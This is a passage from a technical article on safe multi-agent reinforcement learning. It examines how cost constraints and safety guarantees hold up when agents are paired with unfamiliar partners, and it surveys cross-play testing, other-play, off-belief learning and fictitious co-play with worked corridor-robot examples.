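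Twelve pairs also provide less evidence than they seem to, because they come from only four runs. If each run picks a side as if by a fair coin toss, there is a one in eight chance that all four pick the same side. Every entry in the matrix would then be zero, although half of all pairings with future runs would collide. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) warns that when every run plays every other, a few odd runs can also distort the average score, because each run appears in many pairings. With five runs, a single bad one appears in 40 per cent of the pairs. Using each run in only one pair would keep the results independent, but it would require many more runs.

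The same paper compared eleven implementations of agents for zero-shot coordination and found that agents scored as well when paired across implementations as within one. Cross-play between random seeds may therefore reasonably stand in for meeting another developer's version of the same method. However, this finding covers only scores, and other developers may well use a different method.

### A shared budget that each run divides differently

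A team with a new partner can break a limit even when no conventions clash. Suppose two hospital delivery robots may together spend at most 10 minutes per shift in a corridor that patients use. In training run A, robot 1 learns to spend 7 minutes there and robot 2 learns to spend 3. In training run B, robot 1 learns to spend 3 minutes and robot 2 learns to spend 7. Both teams meet the limit exactly.

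If robot 1 from run A is paired with robot 2 from run B and each behaves as it did in training, the pair spends 14 minutes in the corridor. Neither robot has done anything unusual or met an unfamiliar situation. The opposite pairing spends only 6 minutes, so the mean of the two mixed pairs is 10, the same as in self-play. The two means always match when the time each agent spends in the corridor doesn't depend on its partner, because swapping partners only rearranges the same four numbers. The problem therefore can't show up in the mean of the matrix, but it does show up in the share of mixed pairs over budget (one half) and in the worst pair's time (14 minutes).

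Larger teams can exceed the constraint limit by more. In some training run, the agent in any given position might have learned to use nearly the whole limit, so a mixed team of $n$ such agents can reach a total of almost $n$ times the limit.

Training rarely leaves a margin for the extra collisions a new teammate may cause, because taking more risk usually brings more reward. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) trained robots to reach their goals with a limit of either 1 or 6 on each agent's collision cost per 100-step episode. The average cost settled near the limit each time, at roughly 0.01 and 0.06 per step. If a team already uses its whole budget with familiar partners, a new partner that causes more collisions will push it over the limit.

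An obvious remedy is to divide the budget beforehand. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini et al., 2025) did this to compare individual limits with a team limit, giving each agent an equal share of the team's limit. With 5 minutes each, any two hospital robots stay within the 10-minute budget, provided that neither makes the other linger. But the equal split rules out both divisions the robots found for themselves, and the team will make fewer deliveries if only one robot's deliveries require the patient corridor.

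The experiments in that paper give a rough idea of how much flexibility helps. Its method, entropic exploration for constrained multi-agent learning (E2C), gives agents extra reward for reaching unusual observations. It estimates how unusual an observation is by counting similar ones or measuring the distance to its nearest neighbours. In two collision-avoidance tasks, with ten runs per method, both versions of E2C outperformed an ordinary constrained algorithm, and the version with a team limit performed best in one of the tasks.

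Aydeniz and colleagues chose this kind of exploration because the usual entropy bonus encourages random actions, which can make a strict safety limit harder to meet. Their choice may make separate runs less compatible, since a larger entropy bonus made them compatible in the Hanabi experiments by Forkel and colleagues. Rewarding unusual observations should make more situations familiar to an agent, but it doesn't encourage separate runs to divide a budget the same way or settle on the same side of a corridor.

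Agents also divide up manoeuvres. In an example from *SafeDiSTL*, three robots carry a load past an obstacle. One has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. Penalising all three equally leaves them stuck, so the method assigns more of the penalty to the robot whose actions most influenced the clearance. This teaches the robots distinct roles. If a robot that learned to push forwards in another run replaces the one that pushes sideways, there may be no robot to steer the load away from the obstacle.

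### What the multiplier responds to

Gu and colleagues introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation), two constrained algorithms that later studies often use as baselines. In both, the current team plays a batch of episodes, from which critics estimate future reward and cost. The agents then update their policies one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the updates made before its own. The updated team plays the next batch.

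MAPPO-Lagrangian scores each action by its advantage, meaning how much more reward it brings than the agent's average action in that state. It then subtracts the corresponding advantage in cost, multiplied by $\lambda$. A clipping rule keeps the new action probabilities close to the old ones. Gu and colleagues use separate multipliers for the individual limits. With a single team limit, the standard update given in *SafeDiSTL* is

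$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the cost of the current team, estimated from its own episodes. A possible future partner has no effect on this number.

The corridor shows what follows. Without waiting, a pass earns 1 and a collision costs 1, so $J_C = 1 - J_R$. The penalised objective is then

$$J_R - \lambda(J_C - d) = (1+\lambda)J_R - \lambda(1-d),$$

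and the slope that drives robot 1's update is

$$(1+\lambda)\,p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

This is the slope from ordinary self-play, multiplied by $1+\lambda$. The penalty is the same for left and right, but it makes the robots settle sooner on whichever side has the early lead. Once they stop colliding, their cost falls below the budget and $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero. The robots now satisfy the constraint in training, but with a mismatched partner they are as unsafe as they would have been without it.

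### What the cost critic predicts

A cost critic estimates the future cost of an agent's action, assuming that its teammates act on their current policies and that all agents keep following their current policies afterwards. For robot 1 in run A, the correct estimates are 0 for keeping left and 1 for keeping right. With a partner from run C, they are 1 and 0. If designers used the run A critic after training to warn of danger, then with this partner it would flag keeping right, which is safe, and fail to flag keeping left, which causes a collision.

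A model that predicts cost accurately during training can still be wrong about a team with a new partner. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes agents that learn partly inside a learned model of their environment, which also predicts the team's cost. Over the first million interactions, the researchers compared the model's predictions with the actual cost in the same training batches. On two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, the model correctly predicted zero cost for a long opening phase and detected the first costs when they appeared. This is good evidence that the model was accurate for the team that produced those batches, but a new partner would produce different batches.

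### How far the guarantee reaches

In each MACPO update, an agent looks for the policy that most improves reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit and KL divergence from the current policy below a small threshold. If approximation errors still produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit, the next update aims only to reduce cost.

Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure meets every limit at every iteration. The proof relies on an inequality for the change from the current joint policy $\pi$ to a new one, $\pi'$. For a cost of agent $i$, it is

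$$J_C^i(\pi') \le J_C^i(\pi) + L^i + \nu \sum_{h} D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_h, \pi'_h), \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_C^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L^i$ is the change in cost predicted from the current team's behaviour when agent $i$ changes its policy, and $A_C^i$ is the cost advantage. The sum adds up how far each agent's policy has moved, measured by its largest divergence in any state. Aydeniz and colleagues derive a similar inequality for team limits.

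The inequality still holds when a partner is replaced, because that is a change of joint policy like any other, but the bound becomes too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600, so the divergences must add up to less than about 0.000025 to keep the last term below 1. Designers can aim for this during training by taking tiny steps. But replacing a partner that keeps left 99 per cent of the time with one that keeps right 99 per cent of the time gives a divergence of about 4.5, which makes the last term roughly 178,000.

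The guarantee is incomplete even for the original team. The implemented algorithm uses average divergences and approximate costs instead of the exact quantities in the proof. Du and colleagues also point out that the proof assumes the agents' value functions are known. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard constraints.

Alatur and colleagues identify a deeper problem with multipliers. For a single agent under a cost constraint, the best penalised solution has the same value as the best constrained one, a property called strong duality. They prove that strong duality can fail when several agents act independently, and that solving the penalised problem may then produce an unsafe joint policy. The corridor illustrates why independence matters: the robots would collide half the time if each tossed its own coin to choose a side, but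 never if they shared one toss and both kept left on heads and right on tails.

Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids multipliers. The team starts from a safe joint policy, and the agents take turns solving a single-agent constrained problem while the others keep their policies fixed. Every intermediate team is safe, but each step depends on the other agents staying unchanged, so the safety guarantee does not cover a team in which one of them has been replaced.

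Gu and colleagues' experiments come close to a practical case of partner swapping. Their agents control different body parts of a simulated robot, such as groups of legs, and must keep it from crashing into unsafe areas. Both algorithms brought the cost to about zero in five runs per task. Gu and colleagues motivate these tasks with modular robots that people can quickly assemble for different jobs. A leg module from one training run might be attached to a body from another, but the reported costs are for parts that learned together.

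### When safety depends on messages

Messages can prevent collisions that agents could not foresee from their own observations, but they add another convention that a new partner may not share. In Patel and Truong's Co2PO, for example, agents communicate through a shared blackboard. At every step, each agent estimates the probability of a costly event in the near future. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the agent posts it along with a summary of its position, a vector representing its intent, and a yield flag between 0 and 1. Each of the other agents retrieves the entries whose position summaries are most similar to its own, and its policy takes them as additional input.

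If a Co2PO agent meets a partner that has no access to the blackboard, the agent finds no entries and its network receives a row of zeros. It received the same zeros in training whenever no teammate predicted danger. The agent therefore reads the missing entries as a sign of safety, and it may behave most confidently when its partner cannot warn it.

A Co2PO partner from another run can post entries in the right format, but they may not mean the same thing. Training ties the hazard estimate to actual costs, so a high value should indicate danger in any run. It doesn't fix the meaning of the intent vector or the yield flag in this way. Their meaning depends on how teammates respond to them. One team may use a high flag for "I will give way" and another for "give way to me", and either convention would work within its own team. If agents from the two teams met and each expected the other to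 yield, they would collide even though both were using the flag as they had learned to.

Co2PO improved reward on the locomotion tasks, where the best return among versions that met the budget averaged 1,709, compared with 1,593 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its final cost was higher, at 12.3 compared with 1.5, though Patel and Truong consider it within the feasible range. By removing parts of the system, they found that the shared memory and the hazard-triggered messages both contributed. A team that benefits more from its messages could lose more when a partner cannot use them.

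Du and colleagues' robots also exchange learned messages. The trained network works in teams of different sizes, which Du and colleagues call zero-shot transfer. However, all robots in the larger teams use the same trained model, so every new teammate already has the same message system.

### If the new partner is almost the same

Perhaps a partner that differs only slightly from the old one, such as a lightly retrained version, can do only slight harm. To check this, suppose that in any situation, the probabilities the two partners give to any set of actions differ by at most $e$ (a bound on their total variation distance). Each step has a cost between 0 and $c_{\max}$, and the ego agent's policy stays the same.

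Imagine two episodes side by side, one with each partner, where everything else depends on the same random draws. It is possible to match up the partners' random choices so that, as long as both episodes are in the same situation, the partners act differently with probability at most $e$ per step. Until the first difference, the episodes are identical. By step $t$, counting from 0, the partners have made $t+1$ choices, so the probability that the episodes have separated is at most $(t+1)e$. After separating, they can differ in cost by up to $c_{\max}$ at each step. Adding this up gives

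$$|J_C(\pi_1, \pi_2') - J_C(\pi_1, \pi_2)| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (t+1)\, e\, c_{\max} \;=\; \frac{e\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how many chances the partner has to act differently, and the other reflects how long the consequences can last. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c_{\max} = 1$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is 100, which equals $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the largest discounted cost any team can incur. The bound therefore gives no assurance about a partner that behaves differently in at most one action out of a hundred.

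Part of this comes from a loose step in the derivation. The probability of separation cannot exceed 1, and using its exact upper limit, $1-(1-e)^{t+1}$, gives

$$\frac{e\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-e))},$$

or about 50 for the same numbers. No general argument can do better, because some environments reach this figure. If one unexpected action jams a doorway and every later step has a cost of 1, the cost really does rise from 0 to about 50. To guarantee an increase of at most 1, $e$ would have to be about 0.0001, one differing action in ten thousand.

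In many environments, surprises do less damage because agents recover from small ones. A designer who can show that an unexpected action affects only the next five steps could prove a much tighter bound. But whether the effect is that brief depends on how the ego agent and the environment respond to surprises, and training with a single predictable partner provides little evidence about that.

The bound is even less useful when conventions clash. A partner that keeps right instead of left differs by $e = 1$ in the one situation that matters, even if it behaves identically everywhere else.

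### Which constraints are most exposed

How easily a new partner can break a limit depends on whose behaviour determines the cost and on whether the limit applies to a total or to every step. The hospital robots illustrate each combination.

| Limit | Example | How a new partner can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, cumulative | Each robot spends at most 5 minutes in the patient corridor | It blocks the usual route, so the ego robot takes longer |
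| Individual, every step | A robot never exceeds its own speed limit | It pushes the robot or a load they both carry |
| Team, cumulative | The robots spend at most 10 minutes there in total | It uses more than the share that the old partner left |
| Team, every step | The robots never touch | It follows another convention once |

An individual limit is least likely to fail with a new teammate when it covers something the agent fully controls. For example, a robot that caps its own motor speed will usually obey the cap with any partner. The individual collision limits that Du and colleagues use are more likely to fail, because a collision also depends on the other agent.

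Cumulative team limits can fail because of habits that are harmless on their own, as with the 7 and 3 minutes, but they tolerate an occasional surprise if the team has some budget left. A limit that applies at every step can be broken by a single surprise. If a team never enters a forbidden state with its old partner and the new one differs by $e = 0.01$, the same side-by-side argument shows that the chance of a violation within 100 steps could be as high as 63 per cent ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Collision limits that apply to the team at every step are therefore the most vulnerable, unless the ego agent has a response that is safe whatever its partner does. Run-time filters such as shields and barrier functions are designed to provide such a response.

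How a study measures violations also affects what a partner swap can reveal. *SafeDiSTL* scores its "always" constraints by the deepest violation in an episode, such as the farthest a load entered an obstacle's safety zone. A partner that causes ten equally deep violations therefore gets the same score as one that causes a single violation of that depth. In cross-play tests, it would be useful to also report the number of violations and the share of episodes with at least one.

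### Tests with swapped partners

Three arXiv searches found no paper on constrained multi-agent learning that reports constraint cost after swapping partners between training runs. The searches did not cover the wider web, so such a paper may exist, but the experiment is not routine. Studies of constrained methods already train several seeds, so pairing agents from different seeds would require only extra test episodes.

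The closest experiment is in *Nocturne* (2022), the paper that introduced the driving simulator. Half the vehicles in each scene used a policy from one seed and half used a policy from another. The researchers tested all pairings of five seeds on the same 100 scenes and saw no apparent coordination problem. They cautioned that one might still emerge as agents become more capable and learn arbitrary conventions.

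A test with swapped partners should report collisions separately, because a combined score can hide them. For example, the realism score in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* combines nine driving features, and collisions make up 2/11 of its weight. A moderate rise in collisions could be hard to see in that score if the other features stayed the same, although the paper also reports collision rates separately.

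Roads may also be an unusually easy case. Lanes, maps and fixed destinations determine many choices that two robots in an empty corridor have to work out themselves, so policies from separate training runs have fewer ways to be incompatible. Compatible driving policies are therefore weak evidence that warehouse robots, or teams that rely on learned messages, will be compatible too.

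## Other-play and the removal of arbitrary conventions

If training runs become incompatible because each settles on its own arbitrary convention, designers can change training so that such conventions earn no reward. Hu and colleagues proposed other-play as a way to do this. It is a symmetry method that trains a single joint policy, using copies of that policy with shuffled labels as the unfamiliar partners. It needs no population of varied partners, though people often group it with methods that do. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates methods that avoid conventions from methods that train one agent to suit many partners. Hu and colleagues also tried population training in Hanabi, but it did not produce high cross-play scores.

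The experiments below measured score or return, not constraint cost, except for one count of lost games. Other-play's effect on collisions can therefore only be estimated by calculation, and the corridor is simple enough for that.

### Shuffling the labels

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves probabilities and rewards unchanged. For example, if a robot has to reach the middle of a square room, swapping up with down makes no difference as long as the swap applies to both its view and its controls. If two robots share an empty corridor, swapping left with right for both of them is also a symmetry.

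Let $\phi(\pi_2)$ be the policy that behaves like $\pi_2$ after the relabelling $\phi$. Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest $J_R(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, whereas other-play maximises

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J_R(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, all equally likely. If both corridor robots have learned to keep left, each now meets a partner that keeps left in half of its training episodes and one that keeps right in the other half.

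In practice, each agent draws its own random relabelling at the start of every episode. The agent observes the game through that relabelling, and the simulator translates its actions back. The rest of training is ordinary self-play, so designers can add other-play to any self-play algorithm.

A constrained version would average the cost in the same way and require $\mathbb{E}_{\phi}[J_C(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))] \le d$. The Lagrange multiplier would then respond to collisions with relabelled partners as well as with a partner that has already adapted. Each symmetry would also have to leave the cost unchanged. If patients wait on the left side of the corridor, swapping the sides may preserve the rewards but change the risk to patients.

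### Levers and playing cards

In the game with ten levers, relabelling can exchange any of the nine levers worth 1 point for any other, so an agent that pulls one of them rarely matches its relabelled partner. The lever worth 0.9 stays the same under every relabelling because no other lever has that value. Over 30 training runs, other-play agents learned to pull it, although Hu and colleagues remark that it is the only lever self-play would never choose.

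In Hanabi, the five card colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 relabellings. Hu and colleagues started from a self-play algorithm called SAD (simplified action decoder). Some versions also learned to predict whether a card was playable or safe to discard. For each method they trained 12 agents with different random seeds and network designs, and every pairing played 10,000 games.

| Method | Average self-play score | Average cross-play score |
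|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved cross-play with almost no loss in self-play. But the extra task on its own did slightly better, probably because it encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards. Agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly under other-play, while agents with larger networks still learned incompatible strategies. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so shuffling the colours does not discourage it.

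Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. A team loses a life for each card it plays out of order, and the game ends if it loses all three. This happened in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent.

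The failure rate in games with people is the closest that any of these experiments comes to measuring violations of a hard constraint. The self-play agent failed in 17 of 20 games, and other-play nearly halved that rate, to 45 per cent. That would still exceed any sensible safety limit, although neither agent had trained under one. The self-play agent failed this often with people even though it had averaged a good score, 20.99, in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed.

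### The corridor without left and right

Whether other-play stops the corridor robots from colliding depends on which symmetries it shuffles. The version above relabels actions but leaves each agent in its own position, so training could still give the robots fixed roles, with one moving and one waiting. If robots from different runs were then paired, both could have learned to move, and they would collide. Treutlein and colleagues generalised other-play so that its symmetries can also swap the agents, which removes any benefit from fixed roles.

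The following calculation is an illustration and not the result of an experiment. Suppose neither robot has a fixed role, and each moves with probability $p$ and otherwise waits. If both move, the random relabelling puts them on a collision course half the time. The probabilities for one attempt are

$$P(\text{collision}) = \frac{p^2}{2}, \qquad P(\text{pass}) = 2p(1-p) + \frac{p^2}{2}.$$

A robot that always keeps to one side ($p = 1$) collides half the time, and so does one that picks a side by coin toss. If waiting were impossible, other-play would therefore do no better than pairing self-play robots whose training runs had settled on sides at random.

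With waiting allowed, training on reward alone favours the $p$ that gives the most passes per attempt, which is 2/3. The robots then collide in 22 per cent of attempts. That is less than half the rate for robots from separate self-play runs, but far more than the near-zero rate for self-play robots with the partners they trained with.

A limit of 0.01 collisions per attempt requires $p^2/2 \le 0.01$, so $p$ can be at most about 0.141. About 25 per cent of attempts then succeed, and in most of the rest both robots wait. If they keep trying until they pass or collide, the risk accumulates, and the chance that the episode ends in a collision is

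$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.253} \approx 0.038.$$

The collision risk per episode is therefore 3.8 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, the robots would have to reduce $p$ to about 0.039, which would raise the average number of attempts from about 4 to 13.

| What the robots aim for | $p$ | Collision per attempt | Pass per attempt | Collision per episode, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always moving | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
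| Most passes per attempt, ignoring cost | 0.667 | 22% | 67% | 25% |
| At most 0.01 collisions per attempt | 0.141 | 1% | 25% | 3.8% |
| At most 0.01 collisions per episode | 0.039 | 0.08% | 7.6% | 1% |

Other-play removes the reward for agreeing on a side, but the low collision rates come from the option to wait and the cost limit. In general, other-play seems to make agents safer when they have a safe option that needs no convention and cost gives them a reason to use it. In the lever game, the reward was enough to favour the option that needed no convention, but in the corridor, reward alone still leaves a collision rate of 22 per cent.

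Robots can also satisfy the averaged constraint while exceeding the limit with some partners. Suppose the robots move with probability 0.141 but always keep left when they do. They never collide with a partner that also keeps left, and they collide 2 per cent of the time with one that keeps right. The average is 1 per cent, which meets the limit, but the risk with the second partner exceeds it. A robot that picks a side at random for each attempt has a 1 per cent risk with either partner. Designers could prevent the problem by requiring the limit to hold for every relabelling separately.

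Robots that rely on random choices must keep making them after training. Researchers often make trained agents always take their most likely action. For these robots, that action would be to wait, so they would never pass. Treutlein and colleagues show that the best policies under their version of other-play may have to be random.

The limit also holds only if the partner is equally cautious. If the partner always moves, as a self-play robot might, a robot with $p = 0.141$ collides in about 7 per cent of attempts.

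### When the symmetries are unknown or incomplete

Other-play requires designers to supply a list of the environment's symmetries. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note that these symmetries are computationally hard to find, and they offer a method that doesn't need them. They train a series of agents in parallel, each learning to play with the one before it, and report competitive results in Hanabi.

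Another response is to learn the symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) searches for transformations that preserve expected return, including some that are more than relabellings. Hanabi policies trained by other-play with 11 learned transformations had an average other-play score of 23.59. A transformation that preserves return may still change cost, so for safety the search would have to check both.

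A list of symmetries that looks complete can still miss one. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents in a version of *Overcooked* where only one cook sees the recipe. They shuffled the ingredients, but agents that saw their surroundings at fixed map coordinates still formed conventions about positions. When the researchers centred each agent's view on itself, the average cross-play return was 116.8, compared with the 47 that the task's creators had reported. The two set-ups are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that overlooking a symmetry can greatly reduce cross-play returns.

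In other cases, a relabelling that looks harmless removes useful information. On public roads, the law and other drivers have already settled which side to use, so a car trained to treat left and right as interchangeable would ignore a convention that keeps people safe. Treutlein and colleagues deliberately leave out social conventions of this kind and study coordination based only on the structure of the problem.

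### Ties between equally good policies

Even with a complete list of symmetries, other-play can have several best policies that do not work together. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers per round. Each round is worth 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round.

With the labels shuffled, the players can match only by luck in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't, they have to guess again. Either strategy earns an average of 0.5 when both players use it, the best possible under other-play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, and their average is −0.5.

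The corridor has the same problem if the robots meet twice and cannot wait. If they pass safely the first time, and then one keeps to the same side while the other switches, they will collide, even though both learned a policy that is optimal under other-play. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this between optimal policies may also explain the gap of about 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with other-play in Hanabi.

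One proposal adds a tie-breaking rule to other-play. Each designer trains several other-play policies (up to 32 in the experiments) and scores them with a randomly initialised network that all designers share. The network assigns an arbitrary number to each possible history of play, and the designer keeps the policy with the highest average. In two small games, the policies selected in separate runs were almost fully compatible with each other.

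Treutlein and colleagues define the label-free coordination problem, in which designers share an algorithm but no names for actions or observations. They prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal for this problem, but argue that the result exposes a flaw in how the problem is defined, because zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without arbitrary agreements and the tie-breaking relies on a shared random network.

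An arbitrary tie-breaking rule is acceptable for safety if everyone follows it, and one suggestion is that a central authority could recommend such a rule. But a regulator that could do this for the corridor could more simply tell every robot to keep left. Tie-breaking would be more useful across many different tasks where designers have no shared names for the choices.

Differences between implementations seem to matter less. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, eleven implementations that used other-play worked equally well together, but the researchers had first discarded another eleven whose agents did badly even in self-play. A real developer might release a weak agent, so this test is weak evidence about the worst partner an agent could meet.

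### When the designers have different models of the task

Other-play also assumes that the problem is common knowledge, meaning that every designer knows the exact environment, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of rescue robots from several manufacturers in an earthquake zone, each with its own sensors and its own picture of the scene. In the corridor, one robot might detect a cart on the left that the other misses, and only the robot that missed it would treat the two sides as interchangeable.

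Their solution builds this uncertainty into training. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a true environment and gives each agent a different, noisy description of it. The agents act in the true environment, so they learn policies that allow for errors in both descriptions. The combination of this method with other-play is called noisy other-play.

Anwar and colleagues studied lever games with three levers of uncertain value, in which a team lost 2 points if its agents chose different levers. Agents coordinated well when their partner's information was as noisy as they had learned to expect. If one agent had better information, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse information. Training with many noise levels solved this in a 16-round game, where the agents could watch each other and follow the better-informed one. It made little difference in a single-round game,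 where they had no earlier moves to observe, and a robot with one chance to avoid a collision is in much the same position.

Both agents also need the training. When only one of them had trained with many noise levels, the pair did little better than if neither had, so a designer who controls only the ego agent may gain little from this approach. The 2-point penalty was part of the reward, so the study does not show whether agents could keep mismatches below a separate limit.

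### Taking a partner's actions literally

The Hanabi convention in which any colour hint meant "play your fifth card" did not depend on symmetry. Off-belief learning targets the wider class of conventions that includes this one. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) explains that agents at the first level of this method interpret past actions only by their literal content.

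*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy $\pi_1$ on the assumption that all past actions came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually a random one, and that all future actions will come from $\pi_1$. If a partner points out a green card, the agent learns that the card is green but infers nothing from the partner's choice to mention it, because a random partner would have had no reason for that choice. The agent can still give useful hints, since it expects its partner to act sensibly on them. With $\pi_0$ and one other setting fixed, the procedure has a unique solution, so separate runs should reach the same policy. Designers can then repeat the training with $\pi_1$ in place of $\pi_0$, and each repetition lets agents infer more from each other's actions.

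For example, in a small game, Alice knows whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob gains 10 points for the team if he guesses correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. Alice can signal with a light, which loses no points, or remove the barrier that hides the pet, which loses 5. Self-play agents use the light, but agents from separate training runs can give it opposite meanings, so about half of the mixed pairs score −10. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and score 5 with partners from any run.

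In Hanabi, agents trained with four levels of off-belief learning scored 23.76 in cross-play, compared with 21.77 for other-play agents with the same network design. When paired with an agent trained to imitate human players, the off-belief learning agents scored 16.76 and the other-play agents scored 8.55.

However, the guarantee of a unique policy fails when agents act at the same time, as the corridor robots do. In a single simultaneous choice, the agents have no past actions to interpret, so off-belief learning is identical to self-play. Hu and colleagues propose ordering the choices during training, without showing the second agent what the first one chose.

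A calculation for the corridor suggests that this works only if collisions are penalised. Suppose robot 2 chooses second and assumes that robot 1 picked left, right or wait at random. Each of robot 2's three actions then leads to a pass two times out of three, so reward alone gives it no reason to prefer one. If both robots choose at random, they collide 22 per cent of the time. Any penalty for collisions, however small, makes waiting the best choice for robot 2. Robot 1 expects this and moves, so they always pass safely. But designers must still agree on which robot chooses first, which is another convention.

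### Settling on a choice during the episode

Other-play can stop agents from relying on an arbitrary choice, but some tasks still require them to make one together. Benintendi and colleagues isolate this problem in a game where two players must pick the same card out of five. The players have seven steps to point at cards and then choose in private. Self-play agents always succeed with their own partners but match strangers only at the chance rate of one in five. Other-play agents do no better than chance even with their own partners. Large entropy bonuses, which made agents from separate training runs compatible in Hanabi, do not help with strangers in this game.

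MATE (mutual attention for zero-shot teaming) adds a signal to other-play. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image. At the next step, the partner receives this map translated into its own labels. Training also rewards agents for focusing on relevant objects and on what their partner will look at next. In the card game, MATE agents gradually turned their attention to the same card, and they matched 87 per cent of the time in self-play and 82 per cent in cross-play. Removing other-play, the shared maps or the focus on objects brought the cross-play match rate back to chance.

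The results on harder tasks were positive but less dramatic.

| Cross-play return | Ordinary self-play training | Other-play | MATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Overcooked* with a hidden recipe | 104.2 | 116.8 | 132.2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.229 | not stated in the text | 0.446 |

In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have to reach the same apple and pick it up together. In the *Overcooked* task, the agents' fields of view overlapped for only 262 of 400 steps, which limited how much they could learn from each other's attention.

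A similar signal might help the corridor robots, since each could see which side the other was about to take. But with a cross-play match rate of 82 per cent, 18 per cent of attempts fail, and if each failure were a collision, the collision rate would be 18 times a limit of 0.01. The card game also gives agents no way to decline when the signal is unclear, so it cannot show whether they would learn to wait. And a MATE agent needs its partner to send an attention map, which a person in the corridor would not have. Benintendi and colleagues tested only AI partners.

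## Training with a population of partners under a constraint

Designers can prepare the ego agent for partners that have not trained with other-play, such as people, by training it with many different policies, in the hope that any new partner will resemble one of them. The studies behind these methods measured reward, deliveries or people's preferences, and none set a cost budget. How much the methods help with safety depends on which partners are in the population and how a constraint combines the costs from playing with each.

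### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a two-stage method called fictitious co-play and tested it in *Overcooked*. It works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, with nothing different between them except the random seed.
2. Save three checkpoints of each agent: the untrained network, the version that earns half the final reward, and the finished agent. This gives a pool of 96 partners.
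3. Freeze the partners, so that they no longer learn.
4. Train the ego agent with a partner drawn at random from the pool in each episode.

If $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_K$ are the partners in the pool, the ego agent's policy $\pi$ maximises the average return

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_R(\pi, \psi_k).$$

Freezing the partners means that only the ego agent adapts. In ordinary population play, all the agents learn together, and the shared reward encourages them to become alike, so the population loses much of its variety.

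Agents trained from separate seeds can settle on different conventions, such as which way to walk round a counter, so they mainly address self-play's problem of clashing conventions. However, they are all good at the game by the end of training. Early checkpoints are clumsy and mainly address the other problem, unfamiliar states. They stand in doorways and leave jobs half done, so the ego agent practises in situations that skilled partners never create.

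Strouse and colleagues measured how much the checkpoints contributed by removing them from the pool. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with partners held out from training.

| Test partner | Seeds and checkpoints | Seeds only | Seeds and varied networks, no checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents from other runs | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
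| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The gain with untrained agents is unsurprising, because the full pool contained partners of that kind. The gain with the human proxy is more informative, but part of it may be due to the full pool having three times as many policies as the pool of finished agents. Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks helped only when there were no checkpoints.

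In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups on average across the five kitchens than teams with agents trained through self-play, through population play or with a model of human play. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others. They preferred the agent trained with a human model to the population-play agent, although deliveries with those two did not differ significantly, so people evidently notice something that the score doesn't measure. One participant wrote that some partners knew to move around them while others got "stuck". The fictitious co-play agent spent the largest share of its time moving, which Strouse and colleagues interpret as a sign of fewer collisions.

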